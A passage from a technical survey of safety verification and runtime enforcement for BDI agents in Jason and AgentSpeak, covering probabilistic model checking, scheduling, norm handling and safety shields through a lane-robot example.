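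In *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025) propose a monitor that follows a running agent and updates a Markov chain built before deployment. An analyst supervising the agent can then see how each decision has changed the probability of success.

### CAN and its encoding in bigraphs

LISA simplifies the agent to keep the model manageable. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents*, object that these simplifications depart from realistic BDI agents. They also distinguish their work from the two-stage method that exports AJPF's graph to PRISM, in which the probabilities come from the environment, not the agent. They model the full semantics of CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak with failure recovery, concurrent steps within a plan, and goals that persist until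 a success or failure condition holds.

The models use *bigraphs*, a formalism by Robin Milner in which entities can be nested and linked. An agent's belief base, intentions and plan library become parts of one bigraph. A reaction rule replaces any part that matches its left side with its right side, much as a transition rule changes a configuration. Rules can have weights. If two rules apply to the same state with weights 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 75%. The tool BigraphER applies the rules until it has found every reachable state, then passes the result to PRISM.

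In the probabilistic version, an action has a precondition and a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability and changes to the beliefs. As in PRS, the agent checks the precondition when it executes the action, so a suitable precondition on `move(Y,Z)` would keep the agent from acting on the stale context.

Archibald and colleagues test the method on a robot that has to pack two products before they spoil. The deadlines are 10 and 14 agent steps away. The robot can use a standard wrapping, which breaks 10% of the time, or a more expensive one that never does. They kept the plans the same and varied how the agent selects events and intentions:

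| How the agent selects | Probability that it packs both products |
|---|---|
| the most urgent first | 0 |
| first in, first out | 0 |
| round robin | 0 |
| at random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 |
| the same, but a packed or spoiled product no longer counts as urgent | 0.51 |
| the same, and urgency also reflects how many steps packing needs | 0.97 |

Changing how the agent selects plans raised the last figure only to 0.98. With the best strategy, even raising the standard wrapping's failure rate from 10% to 90% lowered the probability of success by no more than 20%, because the robot used that wrapping less often. A review of only the plans and hardware reliability would have missed what mattered most in this system. Results could differ for another agent because these strategies were designed around one pair of deadlines.

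Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, leave the selections open and use a Markov decision process. In this version of the packing task, both wrapping and moving can fail. Each fails 30% of the time with a cheap bag and 10% of the time with an expensive one. PRISM gives these results:

| Outcome | Probability | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
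| both products packed and moved, lowest | 0 | bad choices make the robot miss a deadline |
| both products packed and moved, highest | 0.6561 | 0.9⁴, with two expensive bags |
| the same with at least one cheap bag, highest | 0.3969 | 0.7² × 0.9² |
| the same with two cheap bags, highest | 0 | the deadlines rule it out |

Two cheap bags would have given a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, if the robot had had time to use them. PRISM also produces the choices that lead to the best result, which are to wrap the more urgent product first, then the other, and then move both to storage. A developer could build these choices into the agent's selection functions.

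In a second example, poor intention selection can make a rover fail even when every movement succeeds. The rover has to perform an experiment at each of two sites. It may drive to the first site, switch to its other intention before doing the experiment, drive to the second site, and switch back. CAN discards plans that have failed, so the rover can eventually run out of plans for moving. The lowest probability of completing both experiments is 0 and the highest is 1.

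For the lane robot, LISA can represent c, the chance that a car arrives, but not q, because every intention advances in every cycle. Probabilistic CAN can represent q, but its environment changes only through the agent's actions, so it cannot represent c. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues let the environment change at the start of every cycle, but without probabilities. Their example is a drone that should park in harsh weather. The original plans let it pause its patrol but not its flight home, and the corrected plans let it pause either.

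### Why AgentSpeak gives no limit on reaction time

The packing robot's deadlines count agent steps, which may take different amounts of time on real hardware. AgentSpeak does not limit even the number of cycles before an agent reacts. However, suppose the agent takes both events and intentions strictly in turn. If a car enters the lane robot's lane when k events are already waiting, and m intentions are ahead of P4 when the agent adopts it, the agent orders the move out of the lane no later than cycle k + m + 1.

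With three events, two intentions and cycles of at most 50 milliseconds, that is 300 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. But the language doesn't limit k, m or the length of a cycle, in which the agent may have to search a growing belief base. Other selection functions can delay P4 further, and fair selection guarantees only that P4 runs eventually. LISA removes the wait for k and m, but its cycles get longer as events and intentions accumulate.

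### Adding deadlines and scheduling

*Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier attempts to make agents meet deadlines. AgentSpeak(RT) lets programmers give tasks deadlines and priorities, but doesn't check whether a real-time operating system can schedule the chosen actions. Another design, RT-BDI, guarantees deadlines for individual tasks but not for goals, so a robot carrying waste could finish every movement on time and still deliver the waste too late.

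Their own design has three layers:

1. The BDI layer gives each goal a deadline and a priority. It looks for a plan that meets the deadline and, if it finds none, asks a planner to generate one.
2. The execution layer checks that the processor has enough capacity for the new plan alongside those already running. If not, it sends the problem back to the BDI layer.
3. The real-time layer runs the plan's actions as tasks under a policy such as *earliest deadline first*, which always runs the ready task whose deadline is nearest.

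Under standard assumptions, earliest-deadline-first scheduling meets every deadline if the tasks together need no more than 100% of the processor's time, which can be checked in advance. This applies to independent repeating tasks that share one processor and can interrupt each other, with each task due before its next turn. For example, a sensing task that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100 and a steering task that needs 30 in every 50 together use 80%, so both always finish on time.

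The capacity check can reject a plan that looks correct. In one test, the planner produced a plan for two robots that achieved their goal in 600 time units and met every deadline. However, the agent could not schedule the plan because the robots' simultaneous actions at the fourth step needed more computation than the processor could supply.

Each action also has a condition that must hold while the action runs. In the design, the agent checks this condition repeatedly and aborts the action if the condition no longer holds. For the lane robot, the condition on `move(b,c)` could be that c has no car. This check would detect a car that arrived after the move began, which even the repaired S_I can't do. The programmer would still have to decide what a robot halfway between two lanes should do next.

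The implementation, which Traldi and colleagues tested in a video game, falls short of the design. It reacts to outside events only after all scheduled tasks have finished. In one run, a player added a second robot at time 15, but the agent didn't notice it until time 20, when the first robot had completed its move. If the lane robot's move took ten time units and a car entered c after one, the agent would not react for another nine. The schedule also leaves out the time the agent spends on planning and its reasoning cycle, so the robot could miss a deadline that the scheduler had accepted.

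## Choosing where in the reasoning cycle to enforce a constraint

A developer who can't prove that an agent avoids unsafe moves can still block those moves while it runs. *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), the manual for an early release of the interpreter, lists Java methods that a programmer can override for most steps of the reasoning cycle. The project's configuration file names each agent's custom classes, using `agentClass` for methods of the reasoning cycle and `agentArchClass` for perception, mail and actions. Later releases have changed some of the methods' parameters.

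| Step | Jason method | Information available to a check | What the check can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepting messages | `socAcc` | one message and its sender | goals, plans and belief changes from other agents | whatever the agent does on its own |
| revising beliefs | `buf` for percepts, `brf` for changes made by plans | the current beliefs and the proposed change | doubtful or contradictory changes | unsafe actions based on true beliefs |
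| selecting events | `selectEvent` | the waiting events and the intentions inside them | the response to an event | plans the agent has already adopted |
| finding relevant and applicable plans | none, but a context can call Java code | the beliefs and the plan's bindings | one plan, while its context is false | changes after this step |
| choosing a plan | `selectOption` | all the applicable plans | a plan, in favour of another | changes after this step |
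| selecting an intention | `selectIntention` | the next formula of every ready intention | an unsafe step, for one cycle or longer | later steps of atomic plans |
| releasing actions | `act` | the action with its arguments, and the latest beliefs | that action | actions that the agent should take but doesn't |

### Details that affect each check

By default, `socAcc` accepts every message, so a new Jason agent takes goals and plans from any other agent. The lane robot's programmer could change `socAcc` to accept goals only from the operator and reports about cars only from the camera, and to refuse all plans. But `socAcc` examines one message at a time, so it would still accept the operator's request in the unsafe trace. That request was dangerous only because the robot had another intention.

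Jason's default belief revision makes every requested change, even if it creates a contradiction. A check in `buf` could keep the belief `location(car,b)` until several readings in a row show an empty lane. The method `brf` also receives the intention that requested a change, so it can stop plans from deleting beliefs about cars. All later checks depend on how recent the beliefs are. The setting `nrcbp`, normally 1, controls how many cycles pass between perceptions. If a programmer raises it to 10 to save time, even a check in `act` may use beliefs that are nine cycles old.

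A check in `selectEvent` can give reports about cars priority over other events, which shortens the wait for P4, the plan for getting out of a car's way. The setting `events=requeue` returns an external event to the queue if no plan is applicable, so the agent can try P4 again if the next lane is occupied. With this setting, P4 should also check that the car is still there, and another plan must handle the event once the car has gone, or the event will be requeued forever.

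Jason has no method for filtering relevant or applicable plans. A programmer can call Java code from a plan's context, but the call protects only the plans that contain it. A check in `selectOption` covers every plan, including any that arrive by message. However, Jason normally passes this method only the first set of bindings it finds for each plan. Suppose an unguarded escape plan could take the robot from b to either a or c. If the first binding is a and there is a car in a, the check rejects the plan even though c is free. Adding the annotation `all_unifs` to the plan makes Jason pass both bindings to `selectOption`.

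A programmer can override `selectIntention` so that the agent skips an intention whose next step is unsafe. But once an atomic plan has started, Jason doesn't call this method again until the plan finishes, so the check doesn't cover the plan's remaining steps.

The last opportunity is `act`. After requesting an action, an intention waits for the result. If the check silently discards the action, the intention waits forever, so the check has to report a failure:

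```java
public class GuardedArch extends AgArch {
    public void act(ActionExec action, List<ActionExec> feedback) {
        if (entersOccupiedLane(action)) {
            action.setResult(false);   // the action failed
            feedback.add(action);      // return the result to the agent
        } else {
            super.act(action, feedback);
        }
    }
}
```

The programmer writes `entersOccupiedLane`, which checks for the belief `location(car,Z)` when the action is `move(Y,Z)`. This check needs no record of earlier steps, but a requirement about the order of several actions needs a monitor that keeps one, such as a safety shield attached to a plan.

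### The lane robot with a check at two different steps

Suppose the robot has accepted P5, the plan that moves without checking for cars, and also has a plan for waiting:

```
(P6)  +!location(robot,X) : true
          <- .wait(1000);
             !location(robot,X).
```

The plans are in numerical order, and `selectOption` takes the first applicable one. We can put the check in `selectOption`, to remove any plan that would move the robot into a lane the agent believes has a car in it, or in `act`, as in the code above.

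| Situation | Check in `selectOption` | Check in `act` |
|---|---|---|
| the agent already believes there is a car in b | rejects P5, and the agent waits under P6 | the agent adopts P5, and the check blocks the move |
| the agent learns of the car after choosing a plan | the robot moves into b | blocks the move |
| a plan looks up the lane as it runs, with `?adjacent(Y,Z); move(Y,Z)` | can't tell which lane Z will be | blocks the move if Z is occupied |
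| a plan folds the robot's arm before moving into an occupied lane | rejects the plan before it starts | blocks the move after the arm has folded |
| the sensors miss the car | the robot moves | the robot moves |
| a car enters the robot's own lane | no effect | no effect |

The second row covers the stale context. With the probabilities used earlier for the unsafe trace, the agent would go ahead with 1 in 51 of the moves it chose while the lane was clear, even though it had since learned of a car. The check in `act` blocks these moves, but a car can still arrive after the check and before the wheels move.

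The check in `act` is safer but can make the robot repeat a failed plan. When it blocks P5's move, the goal fails. If the program has the retry plan for `-!location(robot,X)`, the agent posts the goal again and `selectOption` returns P5 again, so P6 is never tried. If each attempt takes two cycles of 50 milliseconds, a car that stands in b for a minute causes 600 blocked moves. Without the retry plan, the agent gives up the trip after the first blocked move.

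With both checks installed, the one in `act` blocks a move when a car has arrived late. The goal then fails, and on the next attempt the check in `selectOption` rejects P5, so the agent waits under P6. Both checks should call the same Java method to decide whether a lane is occupied. Otherwise one might approve plans that the other always blocks.

### The limits of blocking

A check that can only block actions can enforce "the robot never moves into an occupied lane", because the robot can always comply by staying where it is. The check can't ensure that the waste reaches the bin, because blocking other actions won't make the robot drop the waste if no plan ever calls `drop(waste)`.

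Blocking also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as leaving an occupied lane within two cycles, which the robot violates by doing nothing. It works only for safety properties that the agent can always satisfy by doing less. A program can generate the monitors for these properties. Cassar identifies a class of safety formulas that suppression can enforce, gives an algorithm that turns each formula into a monitor, and proves that these monitors are sound and transparent.

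The two halves of the lane robot's requirement can also conflict. Suppose there is a car in the robot's lane, b, and another in c, the only lane the robot can move to. Moving breaks the first half and staying breaks the second. A check that blocks `move(b,c)` in effect ranks the first half above the second, which may be wrong if the car in c is much further away. The developer should choose that ranking explicitly.

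In Jason, the blocked robot may then stay in b even after c clears. It needs a goal to keep trying. P4 is triggered by a belief instead, so when its action fails, the agent drops the whole intention.

### Maintenance goals

A *maintenance goal* is a condition that the agent should keep true, such as "there is no car in the robot's lane". With a *reactive* maintenance goal, the agent acts once the condition is false. With a *proactive* one, it acts when it predicts that the condition will become false. A programmer can write the reactive kind in ordinary Jason by replacing P4 with four plans:

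```
(M1)  +location(car,X) : location(robot,X)
          <- !leave(X).

(M2)  +!leave(X) : not location(robot,X) | not location(car,X)
          <- true.

(M3)  +!leave(X) : location(robot,X) & location(car,X)
                   & adjacent(X,Z) & not location(car,Z)
          <- move(X,Z).

(M4)  -!leave(X) : true
          <- .wait(100);
             !leave(X).
```

M1 creates the goal when a car enters the robot's lane. M3 moves the robot if the next lane is free, and M2 ends the goal if either the car or the robot has already left the lane. When no plan applies or the move fails, M4 waits a tenth of a second and tries again. For this to ensure that the robot leaves, a lane must eventually become free and the agent must keep selecting the intention. For a fast response, `selectIntention` should also put intentions with this goal first.

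The agent will still follow M1 to M4 whatever else it is doing, and nothing in the program connects them to a particular task. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) lets a programmer put reactive rules inside the plan for a goal, so that they apply only while the agent pursues that goal. This changes the reasoning cycle. When a belief changes, the agent searches each current intention for a matching rule and places that rule's steps before the intention's remaining steps.

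P3 could then contain a rule that makes the plan fail if a car appears in the next lane. In the unsafe trace, the failure step would come before `move(a,b)` in the same intention, so the agent would abandon the plan before moving. This works only if the agent handles the event about the car before it next selects that intention.

In this design, reactive rules can't exist outside a goal, so a robot with no other intentions would react to a car only if it had a goal that never finished. If two intentions contain the rule for leaving a lane, one car can make the robot order `move(b,c)` twice.

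Bordini and colleagues tested their design on a negotiation protocol in which one agent requests bids from eleven others. Their extended version of Jason ran faster than the original, partly because it ignored rules irrelevant to the current goal. They got a similar result with ASTRA, another AgentSpeak interpreter, but noted that the advantage in Jason might be specific to this application.

In a proactive design, the agent has to know what its future actions require. White, Tate and Rovatsos, in *CAMP-BDI*, add a step to the reasoning cycle in which the agent checks its adopted plans for threats. If an outside change has made a later action's precondition false, the agent tries to insert steps that restore it. It can also replace the action with others that have the same effect and, if that fails, replace larger and larger parts of the plan.

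White and colleagues compared this with replanning after failure in a simulated delivery network, where landslips and floods could block roads. They averaged the results over ten runs of 100 deliveries. As the probability that a failure would cause lasting harm, such as damaged cargo, rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the agents that replanned after failure performed worse, while the CAMP-BDI agents performed fairly consistently.

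The lane robot would gain less. It can't restore the precondition "no car in b", because it can't make the car leave, and with four lanes in a row it has no other route to d. It would benefit mainly from the early warning, which could make it wait in a before it commits to a move.

### Norm-aware agents

In this literature, a *norm* is an obligation to bring something about or a prohibition against it, usually with a sanction for violations. Meneguzzi and Luck designed an early way to handle norms in AgentSpeak(L). Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues write in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that, in this design, an obligation adds a goal, a prohibition suppresses plans, and the agent can't deliberately violate a norm.

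That last restriction is an advantage for a safety constraint, but suppressing a whole plan can block too much. If a prohibition on entering b suppressed P3 altogether, the robot couldn't drive from c to d either. *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* criticizes earlier designs for limiting an agent's autonomy more than the norms require. The lane robot's check should therefore reject P3 only when its bindings would take the robot into b.

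Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, take a different view of norms. Their language, N-2APL, lets an agent violate a prohibition for the sake of a more important goal. Each plan has a deadline, an expected duration and a priority, and each prohibition has a priority that reflects its sanction. When the agent considers a new plan, it goes through all its plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps a plan if two conditions hold:

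- the plan can finish by its deadline without making any plan already kept miss its own;
- no effect of the plan violates a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan.

The time this takes grows with the square of the number of plans. Finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, so Alechina and colleagues use a weaker standard. For example, if three plans have equal priority and the first is incompatible with each of the others, the agent may keep only the first, although it could have kept the other two instead.

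This method is unsuitable for the lane robot's safety constraint for three reasons. First, a plan with the same priority as a prohibition may violate it, so the constraint would need a higher priority than every goal. Second, under Alechina and colleagues' transition rules, the agent reschedules only when it considers a new plan. A prohibition on entering b that arrives after the agent has adopted P3 therefore won't stop the pending move, which is the same stale context problem as before. Third, the rules add prohibitions but never remove them, so the robot would have to avoid b long after the car had gone. Giving each prohibition a deadline would solve this, but Alechina and colleagues prove that it would make scheduling intractable.

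An agent can also check norms before it commits to a goal. *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts* (Hübner, Yan and colleagues) implements this in Jason by running a clone of the agent in a simulation of its environment and norms. If the clone violates a norm, the agent searches for different choices among its existing plans. If it finds none that comply, it drops the goal.

In one test, a restricted traffic zone lay between the agent and its destination on a grid. When entry was forbidden only after step 10, the agent cut through part of the zone before then and travelled outside it afterwards. When entry was forbidden only before step 10, the agent waited for six steps and then drove straight through. A check on each action would have detected a violation only when the agent was about to commit it.

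The simulation takes little computation because it follows only the agent's first choice in each state, but the search for alternatives can take exponential time. As printed, the simulation stops only when the clone reaches the goal or violates a norm. It needs a step limit, because it would run forever if the clone drove in circles, as the lane robot can when the adjacency facts run in both directions. More seriously, Hübner and colleagues assume that only the agent changes its environment, so the simulation would never predict a car's arrival, and the robot would still need a check in `act`.

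### Choosing plans by values

Winikoff and colleagues handle norms without changing Jason. They give each plan a description of its consequences, such as its speed and cost, and define which descriptions the agent prefers. They then add a condition to each plan's context that makes the plan applicable only if the agent doesn't prefer another usable plan for the same goal.

In one example, an agent travelling to work decides whether to buy a train ticket, which costs 1, or travel without one, for which the expected fine is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket's cost by a factor that is lower if it values public services. It buys the ticket if the factor is 0.5 and knowingly travels without one if the factor is 2.

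For a norm that forbids an action, they replace the action with a goal that has one plan for violating the norm and another for complying with it. The complying plan does nothing, which works for their example of not making a phone call on a train but would be dangerous for the lane robot. Suppose a plan contains `move(c,d); drop(waste)`, and the agent complies with a norm against entering d. The goal that replaced the move succeeds, so the plan continues and the robot drops the waste in c. The complying plan should instead fail, so that the agent doesn't continue as if it had moved.

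Norms that forbid a state, such as a robot being in the same lane as a car, are harder to enforce than norms that forbid an action, because the agent has to predict which plans lead to that state. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that causes the state instead. This would stop the robot from driving into an occupied lane, but not from staying in one.

A ranking also can't rule out a plan that has no competitor. If P5 is the only applicable plan, the agent selects it however low it ranks. The developer can always include a safe alternative, such as P6, and rank it above any unsafe plan. Or they can enforce the safety constraint separately and use preferences only to choose among plans that satisfy it.

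Dennis and colleagues put an ethical policy into an agent's plan selection and used model checking to verify that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) cites this line of work among methods for checking agents before deployment. The proof shows that the agent follows its policy, but not that the policy is right or that any available plan is acceptable.

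### Constraints on the agent's own goals and plans

Costantini argues that checking before deployment isn't enough for agents that learn or that work with unfamiliar agents, and proposes that agents also check themselves as they run. The designer writes temporal formulas about the agent's own state and behaviour. Each formula can specify:

- the past events that make the check necessary;
- a property that should hold over some interval;
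- future events that would make the property irrelevant;
- a repair for when the property fails.

The agent suspends its other activities to evaluate the formula, either when needed or at a frequency that the designer sets.

The invariant J from the earlier proof attempt could be such a constraint. It holds when no intention is about to execute a move into a lane where the agent believes there is a car. The agent could check J after each belief revision and drop any intention that violates it. In the unsafe trace, it would remove the pending move on line 9. If the agent checked only every ten cycles, the robot could be in b before the next check. The repair would then come after the violation, which Cassar calls runtime adaptation rather than enforcement.

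R2, the earlier requirement about intentions, would make a poor run-time constraint. It fails whenever the robot waits for a lane to clear, so the repair would abandon safe trips.

### Who can change a constraint

The agent's own plans can remove a constraint if it consists only of plan contexts. Another agent can do the same with a TellHow or UntellHow message. A Java class is better protected, since AgentSpeak plans can't rewrite it, but they can still change the data that it uses. The step

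```
-location(car,b)[source(camera)]
```

deletes the camera's report of a car. If the robot's own sensors haven't detected the car, both of the checks compared above will then allow a move into b until the camera sends another report. A belief from the robot's own sensors returns at the next perception. To prevent such deletions, the programmer can have `brf` reject any change to beliefs about cars that comes from a plan.

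Preferences need the same protection. The code that Winikoff and colleagues give stores the description of each plan's consequences as an ordinary belief. If another agent sends a Tell with a more attractive description of P5, the receiving agent then holds two descriptions of P5, and the plan counts as the best if either is good enough. Requiring `source(self)` on these beliefs would exclude the other agent's version, but the receiving agent's own plans could still change them.

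Bordini and colleagues say that other code can't override the rules inside a goal's plan because the agent finds those rules first. But in their printed algorithm, the agent collects matching plans from inside and outside the intention into one set, and the selection function chooses from it. The inner rules are protected only if that function always selects them over outer plans. Even then, an outer plan can take over when an inner rule's context is false.

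Costantini deliberately lets agents change more. A repair may replace one of the agent's software components, and an agent may refuse to follow built-in behaviour that conflicts with ethical rules it has learned. If the lane robot could refuse its check on moves in this way, a badly learned rule could disable the check. The developer would have to prevent the agent from repairing or overruling the check, or put it in a monitor outside the agent.

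A message that adds a car or a prohibition can only make the robot more cautious about entering a lane, although a malicious sender could use such messages to keep it from ever moving. A message that removes one can cause a collision, so `socAcc` should accept it from far fewer senders. The developer should change the check itself in the project's files, with the agent stopped, and then repeat the proofs and tests that depend on it.

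## Attaching safety shields to plans

A *safety shield* is attached to one plan. It records a trace of what happens while the agent carries out the plan, and stops any step that would make the trace violate a temporal formula. It can therefore enforce a requirement such as "after picking up waste, the robot never drives until it has folded its arm", which the check in `act` can't enforce because it keeps no record of earlier steps. *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) outlined the idea for AgentSpeak, and *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023) gives the full design.

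The agent checks a plan's context once, before the plan starts, but it checks the plan's shield at every step until the plan finishes, including the steps of plans for subgoals. A context can refer only to beliefs, whereas a shield's formula can also refer to actions and the order of events.

### Shields in reinforcement learning

The idea of a safety shield comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) kept the program safe while it learned by using a shield that either gives it a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Ferrando and Cardoso describe these shields as penalizing the reward for unsafe commands, but in the original design the penalty is optional and the shield stops the unsafe action either way.

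The shields also differ in how far they look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs in advance by combining the safety formula and a rough model of the environment into a game. The shield allows an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. In their example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. A shield that looked only one step ahead would allow opening it at 97 litres. A second later the tank could hold 99 litres, and then closing the valve would break the three-second rule while leaving it open could cause an overflow.

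Ferrando and Cardoso's shields look only one step ahead because they have no model of the environment. The developer therefore doesn't have to write one. In reinforcement learning, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for a set of grid worlds, but it still has to compute the shield before training starts.

For the lane robot, solving the game would show that no shield can enforce the whole requirement. Traffic could force the robot from lane to lane until it reached d, which it cannot leave. A shield that looks one step ahead would let the robot drive into d.

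### The rules of 2023

The programmer attaches a shield by writing an annotation such as `@shield1[φ]` in front of a plan. While the plan runs, the shield is a tuple ⟨σ, φ, i, ids⟩:

- σ is the trace of events so far;
- φ is the formula, which the implementation expects in linear temporal logic;
- i is the intention that was waiting when the agent adopted the plan, or ⊤ if there was none;
- ids lists the plans that the agent has already tried.

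C_I now contains pairs ⟨i, S⟩ of an intention and its set of shields. These are the rules that change:

| Rule | What it now does |
|---|---|
| ExtEv′ | starts a new intention with a new shield: ⟨[pθ], {⟨[], φ, ⊤, []⟩}⟩ |
| IntEv′ | puts the plan on top of i and adds its shield to those already there: ⟨i[pθ], S ∪ {⟨[], φ, i, []⟩}⟩ |
| RelPlans | returns no plans if the event would violate a shield in S |
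| SelAppl′ | adds the event to the trace of each shield in S, and the chosen plan to its ids |
| ExecAct′₁ | executes an action that violates no shield, and adds it to the traces |
| ExecAct′₂ | discards an action that would violate a shield and, if the plan was for a goal g, posts `-!g` |
| IntEvFail′ | after a violation, undoes the plan's steps and posts the goal again |
| ClearInt2′ | when the top plan finishes, removes every shield whose i is the stack that remains |

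To undo the steps, the agent goes through the trace backwards and reverses each one. It can delete a belief that the plan added, but the developer has to specify how to reverse each action, and some actions can't be reversed. Reversing an action can also be unsafe. If a plan has moved the robot from a to b, undoing the move means driving back into a, where a car may have arrived. The prototype's generated recovery plan, as printed, doesn't pass these reversing commands to the shield first.

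The agent should then try a different plan for the goal. RelPlans is supposed to ensure this:

```
RelPlans(ps, te, S) =
  { pθ : p ∈ ps, θ unifies p's trigger with te,
         and for every s ∈ S:  s_σ · te ⊨ s_φ,
                               depth(s_i, d),
                               id_p = s_ids(d) }
```

Here s_σ · te is the trace with the new event added, and d is a depth in the stack. According to Ferrando and Cardoso's explanation, the agent leaves out plans it has already tried at that depth. The printed condition does the opposite, because `id_p = s_ids(d)` keeps only a plan that is already in the list. A new shield's list is empty, so no plan would qualify.

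The prototype's code implements the intended condition by storing pairs of a plan and a depth, and making a plan applicable only if its pair is not in the list. The rule should therefore require (id_p, d) ∉ s_ids, where d is the depth of the goal being handled. The printed rule instead takes d from s_i, which never changes after the agent attaches the shield. A recursive plan such as P3 needs the current depth because a second copy higher in the stack handles the next part of the trip rather than retrying the first part.

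Anyone who implements the rules as printed will meet other problems:

| Printed rule | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| a shield starts with empty ids, after the agent has already selected its plan | the agent can try the failed plan once more | start ids with that plan |
| Appl posts `-!g` only if C_R is not empty | a shield that rejects a goal empties C_R, so Rel2 discards the goal and its intention | post `-!g` whenever a shield rejects a goal |
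| the rules look for ⟨i, S⟩ in C_I | an intention waiting for a subgoal or an action is in C_E or C_A | keep the shields with the intention wherever it waits |
| ExecAct′₂ checks actions that are already in C_A | the effectors may have started the action | release an action to the effectors only after this check |

A more basic fault is that IntEvFail′ can never apply. The agent reaches it only after selecting a plan for `-!g`, which RelPlans permits only if the trace followed by `-!g` satisfies φ. SelAppl′ then adds `-!g` to the trace, but IntEvFail′ requires the resulting trace to violate φ. The simplest repair is to start the recovery as soon as a shield rejects a step. The prototype avoids the problem with a generated plan for `-!g` that checks a separate record of violations.

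### The lane robot with a 2023 shield

Suppose P3 has a shield for the move from a to b, with this formula:

```
G( +location(car,b) -> (not move(a,b) W -location(car,b)) )
```

W is the weak "until", so after learning of a car in b, the robot must not move there until it learns the car has gone. P3's context covers cars the robot knew about beforehand.

This shield does not prevent the unsafe trace. The percept arrives as the event ⟨+location(car,b), ⊤⟩, which doesn't belong to any intention, so it doesn't reach any shield. When the agent orders the move on line 17, the shield's trace is still empty, so `move(a,b)` doesn't violate the formula and the robot drives into the lane.

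The prototype can even make P3 less safe. Instead of changing Jason's reasoning cycle, Ferrando and Cardoso insert extra commands into the plan:

```
+!location(robot,X) : ...
    <- add_shield(...);
       update_shields(move(Y,Z));
       move(Y,Z);
       ...
```

Jason executes one of these per cycle, so the agent now moves at least two cycles after it checked P3's context. If a car has a 2% chance of entering b each cycle, as before, there is a 4% chance that one arrives between the check and the move. The earlier repair to S_I can't remove this delay, because the move is no longer the first formula of the plan.

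A 2023 shield can react to a car if the plan itself looks for one. Suppose the action `look(Z,R)` sets R to `car` or `clear`, and the following plan replaces P3 and comes before P6, the plan that waits for a second:

```
(P8)  @shield1["G(not +seen(car))"]
      +!location(robot,X) : location(robot,Y) & not (X = Y) & adjacent(Y,Z)
          <- look(Z,R);
             +seen(R);
             move(Y,Z);
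             !location(robot,X).
```

If there is a car, the prototype's shield rejects `+seen(car)` and the plan fails before the move. On the next attempt the agent excludes P8, so it selects P6 and waits. P6 then posts the goal again at a greater depth, where P8 is available again. The check in `act` gave the same result only with a second check in `selectOption`.

There is still a delay between looking and moving. With the inserted commands, the robot moves four cycles after it looks, and a car travels 3 metres in that time, given the cycle length and car speed assumed earlier.

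### The inspection rover and the cost of shields

Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate the 2023 design on a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste at waypoints 1 and 3. A quick plan takes it through waypoint 2 and a slower one through waypoint 4. The quick plan has a shield meant to keep the radiation reading low. If the reading at waypoint 2 is high, the plan fails, the rover drives back to waypoint 1, and the agent tries the slower plan.

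The rover measures the radiation by driving to waypoint 2, so the shield limits its exposure but doesn't prevent it. The shield blocks the belief that the reading is high. The slower plan has no annotation, so nothing checks the reading at waypoint 4. The formula `G(+rad(low))` is also wrong for a trace that contains movements, because it requires every event to be a low reading, and the first movement violates it. It should be `G(not +rad(high))`.

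In a second version, another shield on the inspection plan is meant to make the radiation sensor and the camera agree. Its formula accepts either low readings until the inspection finds the barrel intact, or high readings until the inspection finds a leak. But this shield's trace starts only when the inspection plan does, and that plan's only action is the inspection. Since "until" allows its second condition to hold immediately, the formula accepts either result regardless of the radiation level.

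The performance tests used dummy actions and plans. Inserting the commands into about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. The run-time overhead was not negligible but grew in proportion to the number of commands reported to the shield. Nested shields add the most overhead, because each command has to update every shield below it in the stack. If ten nested plans have 50 commands each, the 500 commands cause 2,750 updates. Ferrando and Cardoso did not measure how often shields prevent violations or how often the second attempt succeeds.

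### Suspending intentions and watching other events

Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (2025), change the design in three ways. Shields now observe events from other plans and agents, because these can also make a plan unsafe. When a shield detects a violation, the agent suspends the intention instead of failing it, since the cause may be temporary. The shields also guard beliefs and goals rather than actions, on the grounds that the effects of actions are often irreversible, hard to predict and domain-specific.

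This last reason applies to the 2023 design, which had to undo earlier steps. An agent that suspends an intention before an unsafe action has nothing to undo, so it could also check actions, which is the check the lane robot needs.

The shield no longer needs the list of plans already tried and becomes ⟨σ, φ, i⟩. SelAppl′ adds each event to the traces of all shields, including those of suspended intentions. IntEvFail′ moves the intention to a new set, C_SusI. Just before the agent selects an intention, a new step, RecSusI, returns suspended intentions to C_I once their shields permit it.

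These rules can't protect the lane robot until its program is changed. SelAppl′ runs only when the agent has found an applicable plan, so an event without one never enters a trace. In the unsafe trace, no plan responds to the car in b, so the shield still doesn't register it. The program needs plans that respond to every report about a car, even if those plans do nothing. They have to come after P4, or the agent would select them instead of getting out of the way.

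P3 also has to put the move inside a subgoal, because the rules no longer check actions:

```
(P3s) @shield1[φ]
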